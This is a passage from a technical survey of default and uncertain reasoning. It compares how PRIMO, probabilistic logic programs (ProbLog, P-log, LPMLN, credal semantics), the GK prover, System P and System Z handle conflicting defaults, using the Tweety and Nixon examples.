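| Original | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.05 | 1.95 | hops |
| "Emu" at 0.8, product | 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.96 | 2.04 | flies |
| "Emu" at 0.8, minimum | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.00 | 2.00 | tie |
| "Emu" at 1, strengths swapped | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.95 | 2.05 | flies |

Bonissone and colleagues state that flying wins when "emu" has degree 0.8, but do not say which t-norm they assume. Four of RUM's five t-norms give that result. The result also depends on having evidence that the animal is a bird, separate from the evidence that it may be an emu. Without that separate evidence, "bird" also has degree 0.8. With the product t-norm, the highest degree of "flies" is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and hopping wins again.

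In the last row of the table, the user is certain that the animal is an emu, but the strengths of the two rules are swapped. The general rule about birds now has strength 0.9 and the specific rule about emus has 0.8, so the program concludes that the emu flies. The original result therefore came from the rules' strengths, not from the fact that emus are a kind of bird, because PRIMO has no principle of specificity. Rich's requirement that narrower rules have higher factors would forbid the swap, but whoever writes the rules would have to enforce it.

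*Extending Automated Deduction for Commonsense Reasoning* (2020) describes a theorem prover that attaches numerical confidences to its rules but uses a separate taxonomy of classes to discard a general default when a more specific one contradicts it. The paper notes that there is no reason to rate "birds can fly" much higher or lower than "penguins can't fly". This approach agrees with Neufeld and Poole's view that some extensions are wrong and that numbers should be used only to choose among the rest.

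### Degrees that are not probabilities

A t-norm computes the degree of a conjunction from the degrees of its two conjuncts alone, but the probabilities of two events do not determine the probability that both occur. Flaminio, Inoue and Kozhemiachenko (2026), in *Probabilistic Abduction in a Fuzzy Logic Framework*, give an example in which a day is sunny with probability 1/2 and warm with probability 1/2. The product t-norm gives 1/4 for a day that is both, which is correct if the two are independent. The minimum gives 1/2, which is correct if the sunny days are exactly the warm ones. RUM's most conservative t-norm, max(0, a + b − 1), gives 0, which is correct if no sunny day is warm. Each t-norm is therefore correct only under some assumption about how the events are related.

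In *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?* (1994), Dubois and Prade argue that the problem affects every measure of uncertainty about statements that are either true or false. Suppose "it will rain" and "it will not rain" both have degree 1/2. "It will rain and it will rain" should have degree 1/2, while "it will rain and it will not rain" should have degree 0. But any function that uses only the two degrees must give both conjunctions the same value. Degrees of truth can avoid this problem. If a room is half warm and half bright, a function of those two degrees can determine how far it is both. In *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* (2001), Dubois and Prade add that a fully compositional measure of belief either reduces to plain true and false or can express very little.

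*Integrating Case-Based and Rule-Based Reasoning* (1990) describes RUM's reasoning as possibilistic, and RUM's designers did not claim that its degrees were probabilities. The paper presents the five t-norms as options that let the user make the calculation more conservative or more liberal. RUM also keeps the evidence for and against a statement separate, so it can represent ignorance, which a single probability cannot. PRIMO needs the degrees only to rank the labellings, and a ranking can be right even if the degrees are rough.

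But the ranking also depends on the t-norm. With "emu" at 0.8 and the strength of the flying rule lowered to 0.75, the extension in which the emu flies scores higher under the product (0.75 against 0.72), and the one in which it hops scores higher under the minimum (0.8 against 0.75). Justifying the conclusion therefore requires justifying the choice of t-norm.

The top-ranked extension can also contain a conclusion that is probably false. In the earlier example, "emu" has degree 0.8 and the product is higher for flying. Suppose the animal is an emu with probability 0.8, that 90% of emus hop, and that no bird both hops and flies. Then at most 10% of emus fly. Even if every other bird flies, the probability that this one does is at most 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. PRIMO still selects flying, because it compares the doubtful emu rule with a bird rule that should hardly count for an animal that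 is probably an emu.

In *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, Elkan (1993) reported that fuzzy logic, which also computes with degrees of truth, had many successful uses in controlling machinery. But Elkan found few if any published reports of expert systems in real use that reasoned about uncertainty with it. Elkan argued that the logic's limitations had not yet mattered because fuzzy controllers were much simpler than other knowledge-based systems.

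### The midpoint as a convention

Nothing in the logic makes the midpoint the right summary of a range. Bonissone and colleagues called it a measure of the current approximation of a statement's information content, and described their work as preliminary. In the emu example, both ranges start at 0, so any fixed fraction of their length would give the same ranking. The choice matters when one conclusion has some undisputed support. If one conclusion has a range of 0.3 to 0.6 and another has a range of 0 to 0.8, the midpoints, 0.45 and 0.4, favour the first, but the upper limits favour the second.

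PRIMO's method of adding up costs has a more serious problem. If nothing supports the negation of a statement with midpoint m, making the statement true adds 1 − m to the total, while making it false adds 1 + m. The total is therefore biased towards labellings that make more of the undecided statements true. This bias does not show in the original example because each labelling makes exactly one of them true.

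We now add the statement "airborne", with a rule of strength 1 that whatever flies is airborne, and another rule that a bird not provably airborne is normally on the ground. These rules contain no new evidence about the emu, but they make "airborne" another undecided statement with the same range as "flies". This adds 0.6 to the score for flying and 1.4 to the score for hopping. The totals become 2.65 for flying and 3.35 for hopping, so flying now has the lower score and is chosen instead of hopping. Leaving the negations out of the sum would create the opposite bias, because false statements would then usually score lower than true ones.

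Using probabilities does not completely remove this dependence on vocabulary. Poole and Provan describe a patient who probably has flu but may have yellow fever. Suppose the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and someone adds a variable for where the patient was two weeks ago, with ten possible places. If a patient with flu is equally likely to have been in any of them, each combination of flu and a place has probability 0.08. If yellow fever occurs only in patients who were in one particular place, the combination of yellow fever and that place has probability 0.2 and becomes the most probable complete description. The probability of flu is still 0.8, so it is a mistake to read the diagnosis from the most probable complete description.

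### When the best explanation is probably wrong

The same mistake can occur without any added variables. Suppose four mutually exclusive explanations cover every possibility. One has probability 0.4 and supports conclusion A, while the other three have probability 0.2 each and support B. A program that picks the most probable explanation concludes A, although B has probability 0.6.

In Poole and Provan's circuit, the search returned the diagnosis that gate a had shorted. Once the engineer has seen the current, the probabilities are as follows.

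| Possible fault | Probability given the current |
|---|---|
| a | 0.409 |
| b and c | 0.383 |
| b and d | 0.256 |
| b, with or without other faults | 0.632 |

The fault "a" is the most probable single explanation, but gate a is probably working and gate b is probably not. (The first three figures add up to more than 1 because several gates may have shorted.) Picking only the best explanation hides that two of the three explanations include a fault in b.

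Poole (1991), in *Representing Bayesian Networks within Probabilistic Horn Abduction*, kept the best-first search but used it to add up the probabilities of explanations. The rules must be written so that no two explanations can both be true. In this example, the explanations become "a has shorted", "a works, but b and c have shorted" and "a and c work, but b and d have shorted". Their probabilities before the observation are 0.0160, 0.0148 and 0.0084, which add up to 0.0391, the overall probability of a current. To find the probability of a fault given the current, the program adds up the probabilities of the explanations that account for both the current and the fault, then divides by 0.0391.

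A user can stop the search early, once the bounds on the probability of the observation are close enough. The total probability of the explanations found so far is a lower bound, and adding the probabilities of the partial explanations still on hold gives an upper bound. In the earlier search, when the program has found explanation a, with probability 0.016, and has partial explanations with probabilities 0.015 and 0.01 on hold, the probability of a current must be between 0.016 and 0.041. However, the program may have to examine many explanations, while the original method needed only one.

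Poole and Provan concluded instead that the best diagnosis depends on how it will be used. Suppose an engineer gains a dollar for replacing a faulty gate and loses a dollar for replacing a good one. Replacing b has an expected gain of 0.632 − 0.368 = $0.26, and replacing any other gate has an expected loss, so the engineer should replace only b. If leaving a faulty gate in place also costs ten dollars, the engineer should replace all four. Neither decision matches any single explanation, and a fault in b alone could not have caused the current. But for someone who wants a coherent account of what happened, "a has shorted" is a better answer than a list of four probabilities. According to Flaminio and colleagues, most work on probabilistic explanation still aims to find the most likely explanation of an event.

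Poole's repair works only for methods whose numbers are probabilities. PRIMO's scores of 2.05 and 1.95 (lower is better) rank the two labellings, but adding the scores of labellings that share a conclusion would not show how likely that conclusion is.

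## Attaching probabilities to rules that allow several answers

Poole could add up the probabilities of explanations because only the faults were random, and the rules leading from faults to symptoms were certain. Probabilistic logic programming bases a programming language on the same division, in which facts hold with some probability and rules derive their consequences.

*SMProbLog* (Totis, De Raedt and Kimmig, 2023) illustrates the idea with a house alarm. A burglary occurs with probability 0.1, an earthquake occurs with probability 0.2, and the neighbour is at home with probability 0.5, all independently. Either event sets off the alarm, and the neighbour then calls if at home. The three facts can be true or false in eight combinations, here called outcomes. Adding an outcome's true facts to the rules gives an ordinary program. The neighbour calls in three outcomes, which have probabilities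 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, so the probability of a call is 0.14.

A rule can be uncertain too. To give "birds fly" a probability of 0.9, the programmer adds a new fact that holds with probability 0.9 and makes it an extra condition of the rule.

The alarm rules have no exceptions, so each outcome has exactly one set of consequences. ProbLog, a widely used language of this kind, accepts only programs with this property, which rules out defaults that block each other.

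### One outcome, two stable models

Answer set programming expresses defaults as rules with "not", where "not p" means that p cannot be derived. The Nixon defaults become

pacifist ← quaker, not nonpacifist

nonpacifist ← republican, not pacifist

The counterpart of an extension is a stable model, or answer set, which Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz defined in 1988. The test resembles Reiter's:

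1. Guess a set S of statements.
2. Delete every rule that has a condition "not p" for some p in S.
3. Delete the "not" conditions from the remaining rules.
4. Derive everything that follows. S is a stable model if the result is exactly S.

Suppose Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, and the guess adds "pacifist" to these two facts. Step 2 deletes the second rule, step 3 shortens the first to "pacifist ← quaker", and step 4 returns the guess. The guess with "nonpacifist" instead passes the same way, so there are two stable models.

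Now let Nixon be a Quaker with probability 0.5 and, independently, a Republican with probability 0.6.

| Outcome | Probability | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Quaker only | 0.2 | pacifist |
| Republican only | 0.3 | nonpacifist |
| both | 0.3 | pacifist in one stable model, nonpacifist in the other |
| neither | 0.2 | none |

"Pacifist" gets a probability of 0.2 from the first outcome. The third outcome has a probability of 0.3, and deciding how much of that "pacifist" should get is the multiple extension problem again.

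### Dividing the probability among the models

The simplest method divides each outcome's probability equally among its stable models. "Pacifist" then gets 0.15 from the disputed outcome and 0.35 in total. An earlier paper on the same system, *SMProbLog* (2021), justifies equal shares by the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most even distribution that the available information allows.

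The language P-log looks similar but gives a different number. *Probabilistic reasoning with answer sets* (Baral, Gelfond and Rushton, 2008) treats every stable model as a possible world. A world's weight is the product of the probabilities of the random choices made in it, and its probability is that weight divided by the total weight of all worlds. The disputed outcome has two stable models, each with the full weight of 0.3, so the weights add up to 1.3. The probability of "pacifist" is (0.2 + 0.3) / 1.3, or about 0.385.

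This method makes an outcome more probable just because the rules disagree about it. The probability that Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican rises from 0.3 to 0.6 / 1.3, or about 0.46, and the probability that he is a Quaker rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. Baral and colleagues call a program incoherent if it does not reproduce the probabilities its author assigned, so this program is incoherent. The author can repair it by limiting the two defaults to cases where Nixon is only a Quaker or only a Republican, and declaring that his pacifism is random if he is both. P-log then assumes that he is equally likely to be a pacifist or not in that case, which contributes 0.15 to a total probability of pacifism of 0.35. An author who knows that only a fifth of Republican Quakers are pacifists can enter 0.2 instead, which lowers the total to 0.26.

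In P-log, defaults can also determine when probabilities apply. In one of Baral and colleagues' examples, a quantity normally has the value 1, but in abnormal circumstances it takes the value 1, 2 or 3 at random. At first the value is 1 with probability 1. If the user adds the fact that circumstances are abnormal, each value has probability 1/3. Ordinary conditioning cannot produce this change, because it only eliminates possibilities, so a value with probability 0 stays at 0. In P-log, observations eliminate possible worlds, as in ordinary conditioning, while new facts and rules can create them. An early implementation diagnosed faults in the space shuttle's manoeuvring system, which has 44 jets and 66 valves.

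LPMLN attaches weights to rules. As *An Algebraic Approach to Weighted Answer-set Programming* (2025) explains, a model's weight depends on which rules it satisfies, and dividing that weight by the total weight of all models gives the model's probability. The weight is e raised to the sum of the satisfied rules' weights. Suppose Nixon is certainly both a Quaker and a Republican, the rules are "pacifist ← quaker" with weight 2 and "nonpacifist ← republican" with weight 1, and a strict constraint forbids being both pacifist and nonpacifist. The model with "pacifist" has weight e² ≈ 7.39, the one with "nonpacifist" has weight e ≈ 2.72, and the one with neither, which breaks both rules, has weight 1. The probability of "pacifist" is therefore 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67.

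Here the stronger rule is more likely to prevail, but the weaker one still can, and there is some chance that both fail. This works only because the rules have no "not" conditions. With the original pair of rules, the weights would not favour either conclusion. In the model with "nonpacifist", the Quaker rule's condition "not nonpacifist" is false, so the model satisfies that rule without applying it. The same is true of the other rule in the other model. Both models therefore satisfy both rules, and they have equal weight whatever numbers the author chooses.

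Counting models also makes the answer depend on vocabulary, as with PRIMO's scores. Suppose we add two rules that block each other, so that a pacifist either marches or writes letters. Every model with "pacifist" then splits in two, though we have learned nothing about whether Nixon is a pacifist. Equal sharing now gives "pacifist" two thirds of the disputed 0.3, which raises its total from 0.35 to 0.4. In P-log, the original program's answer rises from 0.385 to 1 / 1.8, or about 0.56.

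### Lower and upper probabilities

The credal semantics, developed by Fabio Cozman and Denis Mauá, does not divide an outcome's probability among its stable models. *Optimal Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (Azzolini, Mazzotta and colleagues, 2026) defines two bounds on a statement's probability. The lower bound is the total probability of the outcomes in which the statement holds in every stable model, and the upper bound is the total for those in which it holds in at least one. These bounds correspond to sceptical and credulous consequence, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

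The disputed outcome adds 0.3 to the upper probability of "pacifist" and nothing to the lower probability, so the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.5. The interval for "nonpacifist" runs from 0.3 to 0.6. Splitting the pacifist models into marchers and letter writers changes neither interval.

The interval contains every value obtainable by dividing each outcome's probability among its own models. *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2025) reports a theorem by Cozman and Mauá that the distributions produced by such divisions are exactly those that satisfy a certain system of lower bounds. Equal sharing is one such division, so its answer always lies in the interval. P-log's answer can lie outside it. For example, the credal probability that Nixon is a Quaker is exactly 0.5, but P-log gives 0.62.

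This caution may make the answer too vague to use. If an action is worthwhile only when Nixon is a pacifist with probability above 0.4, the interval from 0.2 to 0.5 doesn't determine whether to take it. If Nixon is certainly both a Quaker and a Republican, the interval runs from 0 to 1.

The interval can also be too narrow, because its calculation assumes that the stable models cover every possibility. The lower bound for a floating conclusion such as Ginsberg's "Nixon is political" therefore includes the full 0.3 from the disputed outcome, even though Nixon may be neither a dove nor a hawk.

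Azzolini and colleagues narrow the interval by adding preferences. Their programs may contain weak constraints, which assign a penalty to models with some unwanted feature. Only the models with the lowest penalty in each outcome count. A penalty of 1 for "nonpacifist" removes one of the two models in the disputed outcome. The penalty has no effect when Nixon is only a Republican, since that outcome has no alternative model. "Pacifist" then has a probability of exactly 0.5. As with prioritised defaults, someone has to supply the preference, and the interval remains if the models tie.

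The choice between "every model" and "some model" also affects which explanation is most probable. If Nixon must be a pacifist in every model, the most probable outcome is "Quaker only", at 0.2. If one model is enough, it is "both", at 0.3, so the most probable explanation of his pacifism includes his being a Republican, even though Republicans are by default not pacifists.

Some work on argumentation reports only the credulous figure. *Advancing Algorithmic Approaches to Probabilistic Argumentation under the Constellation Approach* (Popescu and Wallner, 2024) defines an argument's probability of acceptance as the total probability of the outcomes in which some extension contains it. If the arguments for and against Nixon's pacifism attack each other and are present with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, those are also their probabilities of acceptance. They add up to 1.1, so they can't be the probabilities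 of two incompatible conclusions.

An outcome can also have no stable model, like the theory of the three neighbours who avoid one another. The credal bounds then leave out that outcome's probability. Azzolini and colleagues assume that every outcome has at least one stable model, while P-log spreads that probability over the remaining worlds.

### GK: searching for proofs and exceptions

Most answer set systems first replace the variables in each rule with every known individual. This step, called grounding, can produce an enormous program, and it never ends if terms can nest without limit, as in "the father of the father of …". Tanel Tammet's theorem prover GK skips grounding and works with the variables directly. *Structure-Preserving Uncertainty Propagation in First-Order Proof Search* (August 2026) is the latest account of GK.

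GK accepts arbitrary first-order sentences and lets users attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each. Asked whether Tweety flies, it proceeds roughly as follows:

1. It searches for proofs that Tweety flies and proofs that Tweety doesn't, and keeps several of each.
2. Each use of a default in a proof leaves a marker that names the exception, for example "Tweety is injured". GK starts a new, shorter search for a proof of that exception.
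3. If that proof uses defaults, GK checks their exceptions in turn, with still less time.
4. If a proof of the exception survives, GK disables that use of the default.

When GK checks for an exception to a default, it ignores arguments that rest on defaults of lower priority. It also ignores proofs whose confidences multiply to less than 0.5, unless the user changes this threshold. These checks might never finish, so GK limits their time, but it may then accept a default whose exception it would have found with more time.

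Confidences enter the final report in a separate calculation. GK combines all the support for a statement into a number a and all the support for its negation into a number b. Two independent reasons of strength 0.5 and 0.6, for example, give 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The report then has four parts, which add up to 1:

| Part | Formula | a = 0.7, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| support | a − b, or 0 if negative | 0.3 |
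| opposition | b − a, or 0 if negative | 0 |
| conflict | the smaller of a and b | 0.4 |
| ignorance | 1 − the larger of a and b | 0.3 |

A single net figure would be 0 whether a statement had no evidence or conclusive evidence on both sides. The report shows pure ignorance in the first case and pure conflict in the second.

The subtraction is correct only if the reasons for the statement and the reasons against it overlap as much as possible. If the reasons for it are available with probability 0.7 and the reasons against it with probability 0.4, the probability that only the reasons for it are available can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, and is 0.42 if the two are independent. GK's subtraction gives 0.3, the most cautious value.

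Defaults that directly contradict each other follow other rules. If they have equal, explicit priorities, they disable each other, and the disputed share counts as ignorance. In the Nixon example with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, "pacifist" has support 0.2, opposition 0.3 and ignorance 0.5. If the user leaves the priorities out, GK records the disputed 0.3 as conflict and the remaining 0.2 as ignorance. If one default has a higher priority, it keeps its full strength, and the other keeps only the amount by which its strength exceeds the first's. For example, a default of strength 0.6 that outranks an opposing one of strength 0.9 gives support 0.6 and opposition 0.3.

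### A contested premise

The main change in the 2026 version concerns conflicts that arise before the final conclusion. In Tammet's example, one source says with confidence 0.5 that an animal is a bird, and another says with equal confidence that it isn't. The rule that birds fly has confidence 0.9. Nothing directly opposes "the animal flies", but the only argument for it rests on a disputed premise. The last column of the table shows the result if the opposing source has a confidence of only 0.2.

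| Method | Calculation | Result | Opposing source at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every outcome with a proof of "flies" | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Count only those without evidence against "bird" | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.36 |
| Settle "bird" first, then apply the rule | (0.5 − 0.5) × 0.9 | 0 | 0.27 |

GK's older method gives the first answer because it checks for opposing evidence only at the final conclusion. A ProbLog program gives the second if its author adds the condition that there is no evidence against "bird". The new version of GK gives the third, reporting pure ignorance about "flies" and identifying "bird" as the disputed premise.

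The best answer depends on what the confidences measure. Suppose 0.5 is the proportion of such animals that are birds. The second statement then repeats the first, and at least 45% of the animals fly, so 0.45 is a sound lower bound and answering 0 discards information. Suppose instead that the statements come from two independent witnesses, each reliable with probability 0.5 and otherwise uninformative. They disagree, so they can't both be reliable. Ruling that case out, as Dempster's rule does, leaves a probability of 1/3 that the first witness is reliable and gives an answer of 0.3, which is not among the three in the table. GK's 0 means that no undisputed argument remains, and Tammet does not present it as the probability that the animal flies.

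Because GK settles disputes early, it also gives the ambiguity-blocking answer when an argument depends on a contested claim. In the extended Nixon example, Republicans are football fans, football fans support the military and pacifists don't. If the two rules about pacifism have equal priority, neither "pacifist" nor its negation has any usable support. The argument from pacifism then contributes nothing, and GK's definitions give full support to "Nixon supports the military", ignoring the chance that Nixon is a pacifist.

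Disputed exceptions work the same way. Suppose a default of strength 0.9 has an exception with evidence of 0.7 for it and 0.3 against it. GK first subtracts the evidence against, so the exception blocks the default with weight 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the conclusion gets 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. A method that blocks the default whenever there is any evidence for the exception gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

### How GK compares with other systems

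Tammet compared GK with nine other reasoners. Because the reasoners accept different kinds of rules, he classified each translation as exact, approximate or unsupported, and expected the same numbers only from exact translations. On problems without conflict, GK agreed with all four probabilistic systems: ProbLog, smProbLog (an implementation of equal sharing), PASTA (credal intervals) and plingo (weighted stable models). For example, all five systems gave 0.8 for an effect with two independent causes of probabilities 0.5 and 0.6.

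The systems differed on the Nixon example, in which Nixon is a Quaker with probability 0.8 and a Republican with probability 0.6. This example has no faithful translation into ProbLog, and its translation into GK is approximate.

| System | Pacifist | Not a pacifist |
|---|---|---|
| smProbLog | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| plingo | 0.541 | 0.405 |
| PASTA | 0.32 to 0.80 | 0.12 to 0.60 |
| GK, support minus opposition | 0.20 | −0.20 |

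All four systems start from the same probabilities: 0.32 for "Quaker only", 0.12 for "Republican only" and 0.48 for "both". smProbLog splits the 0.48 in half. plingo counts it twice and divides by 1.48, as P-log's definition would. PASTA leaves the split open, and GK sets the 0.48 aside and reports 0.32 − 0.12 = 0.20. None of these calculations is wrong, so a user has to know which one produced a number before acting on it.

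The solvers handled contradictory data differently. In one test, the data contained evidence for and against a statement, with confidences 0.7 and 0.6, and the query concerned a different fact that was certain. GK returned confidence 1, since the contradiction played no part in the proof. PASTA returned no answer, because some outcomes had no stable model. plingo returned 1 after discarding the contradictory outcomes, whose probability was 0.42, and smProbLog returned 1 and reported the 0.42 separately. The solvers without probabilities had to treat both claims as certain and found no stable model. For a knowledge base assembled from many sources, GK's behaviour is preferable.

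GK's search also saved time when grounding was slow. With 2,000 irrelevant individuals in the data, GK answered a question about one bird in 0.39 seconds, while the answer set solver clingo took 100 seconds. But I-DLV, a system that grounds only what a query needs, was faster than GK with 100,000 individuals, taking 0.24 seconds to GK's 5.83.

Tammet also ran GK on Lifschitz's published benchmarks about blocks that are normally on a table. GK reached six of the seven intended conclusions, one of them through a fallback calculation that it flagged as incomplete. It failed on the problem stating that at least one of two blocks is an exception. The intended conclusion is that exactly one block is an exception, but GK does not assume as few exceptions as possible.

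Most of the other tests check that GK computes what its definitions require. Tammet wrote a separate program that samples random cases from those definitions, and its results matched GK's wherever GK completed the full calculation. This is good evidence that the arithmetic is right, but little evidence that the definitions suit real data. The test cases are small, and Tammet chose many of them to bring out differences between systems. No test compares GK's numbers with measured frequencies.

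GK makes some errors without warning. In one test, a rule of strength 0.9 could join any two connected links in a chain of nine certain links. There are many ways to join them all, so the correct value under GK's own definitions is close to 1. GK kept only one proof, which used the rule eight times, and reported 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. GK also applies rules in only one direction when it searches for evidence against an answer. Given that an animal is a penguin with confidence 0.9, that it is not a bird with confidence 0.8, and that all penguins are birds and swim, GK reports 0.9 for "swims". The strong evidence that the animal is not a bird, and therefore not a penguin, has no effect.

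GK cannot reason from an observation back to its causes either. Suppose a burglary has probability 0.1 and sets off an alarm with probability 0.9, while an earthquake has probability 0.2 and sets it off with probability 0.6. When the alarm sounds, the probability of a burglary rises to 0.46, and learning that an earthquake also occurred lowers it to 0.15. ProbLog and P-log can compute these probabilities. In GK, adding "the alarm sounded" as a fact does not change the confidence in a burglary.

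## Reading a default as a conditional probability close to one

Probabilistic logic programs attach probabilities to facts but still treat "birds normally fly" as a rule that applies unless something blocks it. In *The Logic of Conditionals* (1975), the philosopher Ernest Adams proposed reading such sentences as statements about probability, and Judea Pearl brought this reading into artificial intelligence in the late 1980s. "Birds normally fly" then means that P(flies | bird) is extremely close to 1. Because this statement describes birds in general, it stays true when one bird turns out to be a penguin, so nothing has to block it.

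ε-semantics makes "extremely close" precise with a limit. Write A ⇒ B for "if A, normally B". Following the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, a set of defaults entails A ⇒ B if for every δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that

whenever each default in the set has a conditional probability of at least 1 − ε, P(B | A) is at least 1 − δ.

So P(B | A) comes as near to 1 as anyone could want, provided the defaults are reliable enough. Everything known about the individual goes into A. For a Tweety known to be both a penguin and a bird, the question is whether "penguins that are birds normally don't fly" follows from three rules:

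bird ⇒ flies

penguin ⇒ bird

penguin ⇒ ¬flies

By the definition of conditional probability,

P(flies | penguin ∧ bird) = P(flies ∧ bird | penguin) / P(bird | penguin) ≤ ε / (1 − ε)

The numerator is at most P(flies | penguin), which the third rule limits to ε, and the second rule makes the denominator at least 1 − ε. If every default holds with probability 0.99 or more, at most about 1.01% of penguin birds fly, and this bound approaches 0 as ε does, so the conclusion follows. The calculation doesn't use the rule about birds in general. In default logic, two of these rules produced two extensions, and choosing between them required a separate principle of specificity. Here, conditioning on everything known gives the more specific rule priority without that extra principle.

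### The rules of System P

The same conclusion has a proof without any arithmetic. In 1990 Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor studied a small set of inference rules for defaults, which they named System P. Friedman and Halpern, in *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning*, list six:

| Rule | What it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | A ⇒ A | Birds are normally birds. |
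| Left logical equivalence | replacing A by an equivalent condition | If red birds normally sing, so do birds that are red. |
| Right weakening | from A ⇒ B to A ⇒ C, if B logically implies C | Birds normally fly, so they normally fly or swim. |
| And | from A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C to A ⇒ B ∧ C | Birds normally fly and normally lay eggs, so they normally do both. |
| Or | from A ⇒ C and B ⇒ C to A ∨ B ⇒ C | Quakers normally vote and Republicans normally vote, so people who are one or the other normally vote. |
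| Cautious monotony | from A ⇒ B and A ⇒ C to A ∧ C ⇒ B | Birds normally fly and normally have wings, so birds with wings normally fly. |

Cautious monotony settles Tweety's case in one step. Penguins normally don't fly and are normally birds, so penguins that are birds normally don't fly. A longer proof shows that birds are normally not penguins:

1. Penguin birds normally don't fly, so by right weakening they normally "aren't penguins or don't fly".
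2. Birds that aren't penguins also "aren't penguins or don't fly", by reflexivity and right weakening.
3. By "or" and left logical equivalence, birds in general normally aren't penguins or don't fly.
4. Birds normally fly. By "and" and right weakening, they normally aren't penguins.

Sceptical reasoning in default logic, by contrast, violates cautious monotony, as Makinson's example showed.

The rules depend on probabilities that tend to 1. If B and C each fail in at most a share ε of the cases of A, at least one of them fails in at most 2ε of those cases, which also tends to 0 as ε does. The argument fails for a fixed threshold. In an example from Friedman and Halpern, q and r are true together with probability 0.2, q alone with probability 0.4, and r alone with probability 0.4. Each has probability 0.6 and so is more likely true than false, but their conjunction is not. Cautious monotony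 fails too, since the probability of q given r is only 1/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to cut. If 3/4 of vegans are environmentalists and 2/3 of vegan environmentalists avoid palm oil, the share of all vegans who avoid it may be only 1/2.

### Four interpretations, one logic

Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor based System P on the idea that some situations are more normal than others, not on probabilities. Other researchers interpreted "normally" in other ways.

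| Interpretation | What it assigns | A ⇒ B holds if |
|---|---|---|
| Preferential models | an ordering of situations by normality | B is true in all the most normal situations where A is true |
| Possibility measures | a degree from 0 to 1; a statement has the degree of its most possible situation | "A and B" is more possible than "A and not B" |
| Ranking functions | a whole-number degree of surprise; a statement has the degree of its least surprising situation | "A and B" is less surprising than "A and not B" |
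| ε-semantics | a sequence of probability distributions | P(B \| A) tends to 1 along the sequence |

(In every row, A ⇒ B also holds if A is impossible.) On each interpretation, a set of defaults entails another default if that default holds in every structure where all the defaults in the set hold. The four resulting notions of entailment turned out to be identical, and each yields exactly what the rules of System P can prove. Referring to the probabilistic and preferential interpretations, Pearl thought it "remarkable that two totally different interpretations of defaults yield identical sets of conclusions". For a decade, each new logic had produced different conclusions from the others on simple examples, so this agreement looked like a common core.

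Friedman and Halpern later showed that the agreement is "almost inevitable". They replaced all these numbers and orderings by a bare comparison of plausibility, and read A ⇒ B as "A and B is more plausible than A and not B". The rule "and" then amounts to a condition on any three events X, Y and Z that exclude one another:

if "X or Y" is more plausible than Z, and "X or Z" is more plausible than Y, then X is more plausible than "Y or Z".

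Any comparison that meets this condition and a trivial one about impossible events obeys all of System P. Ordinary probability does not meet the first condition. In the example with q and r, let X be "both", Y "only q" and Z "only r". The first two comparisons hold, each at 0.6 against 0.4, but X has probability 0.2 and "Y or Z" has 0.8. Friedman and Halpern also showed why none of the interpretations yields more than System P. A class of structures yields nothing more if, for any list of mutually exclusive statements and any strict order of plausibility, it contains a structure that ranks the statements in that order.

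The four interpretations all assume that a more plausible event outweighs any two less plausible ones combined, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the assumption suits defaults about birds or Quakers. Researchers also learned from this explanation where to look for stronger logics. Restricting the class of structures would rarely help, so a stronger logic has to pick out one particular structure for each set of rules.

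### What System P leaves undecided

System P does not yield "red birds normally fly" from "birds normally fly", which was a strong reason to want a system that allows more inferences. If one bird in a thousand is red, no red bird flies, and every other bird does, then P(flies | bird) = 0.999, but P(flies | red ∧ bird) = 0. Making red birds rarer brings the first probability as close to 1 as desired and leaves the second at 0.

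Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, describe the policy behind this as extreme caution. A conclusion never follows if a rule that overturns it could consistently be added, so adding rules never removes a conclusion. Because "red birds normally don't fly" could be added, we can't conclude that a red bird flies. But almost everything we know about an individual is irrelevant to most questions about it, and a logic that can't conclude that a bird flies once we know its colour is of little practical use. System P also fails to chain rules. If birds normally fly and flying animals are normally airborne, it doesn't follow that birds are normally airborne, because birds might be a small and unusual minority of flying animals.

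### System Z

In 1990 Pearl proposed System Z, which selects a single ranking of situations and draws the conclusions it supports. Lehmann and Magidor arrived at an equivalent method, rational closure, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* (1992).

A situation breaks the rule A ⇒ B if A is true in it and B is false. A set of rules tolerates A ⇒ B if some situation makes both A and B true and breaks no rule in the set. The method is as follows:

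1. Find every rule that the whole set tolerates. Give these rules rank 0 and remove them.
2. Find every rule that the remaining set tolerates. Give these rank 1 and remove them. Continue with rank 2 and so on until no rules are left.
3. Give a situation rank 0 if it breaks no rule. Otherwise its rank is one more than the highest rank among the rules it breaks.
4. Give a statement the lowest rank of any situation in which it is true.
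5. Conclude B from A if "A and B" has a lower rank than "A and not B".

Of the three penguin rules, "birds fly" has rank 0, because a flying bird that isn't a penguin satisfies it without violating the other two. "Penguins are birds" does not have rank 0, because a penguin that is a bird would have to fly under one rule and not fly under another. "Penguins don't fly" doesn't have rank 0 either, for the same reason. Once "birds fly" is removed, a flightless penguin that is a bird satisfies both remaining rules, so both have rank 1. The ranks of the situations follow from the ranks of the rules.

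| Situation | Rules broken | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| bird, not a penguin, flies | none | 0 |
| neither bird nor penguin | none | 0 |
| bird, not a penguin, doesn't fly | birds fly | 1 |
| penguin and bird, doesn't fly | birds fly | 1 |
| penguin and bird, flies | penguins don't fly | 2 |
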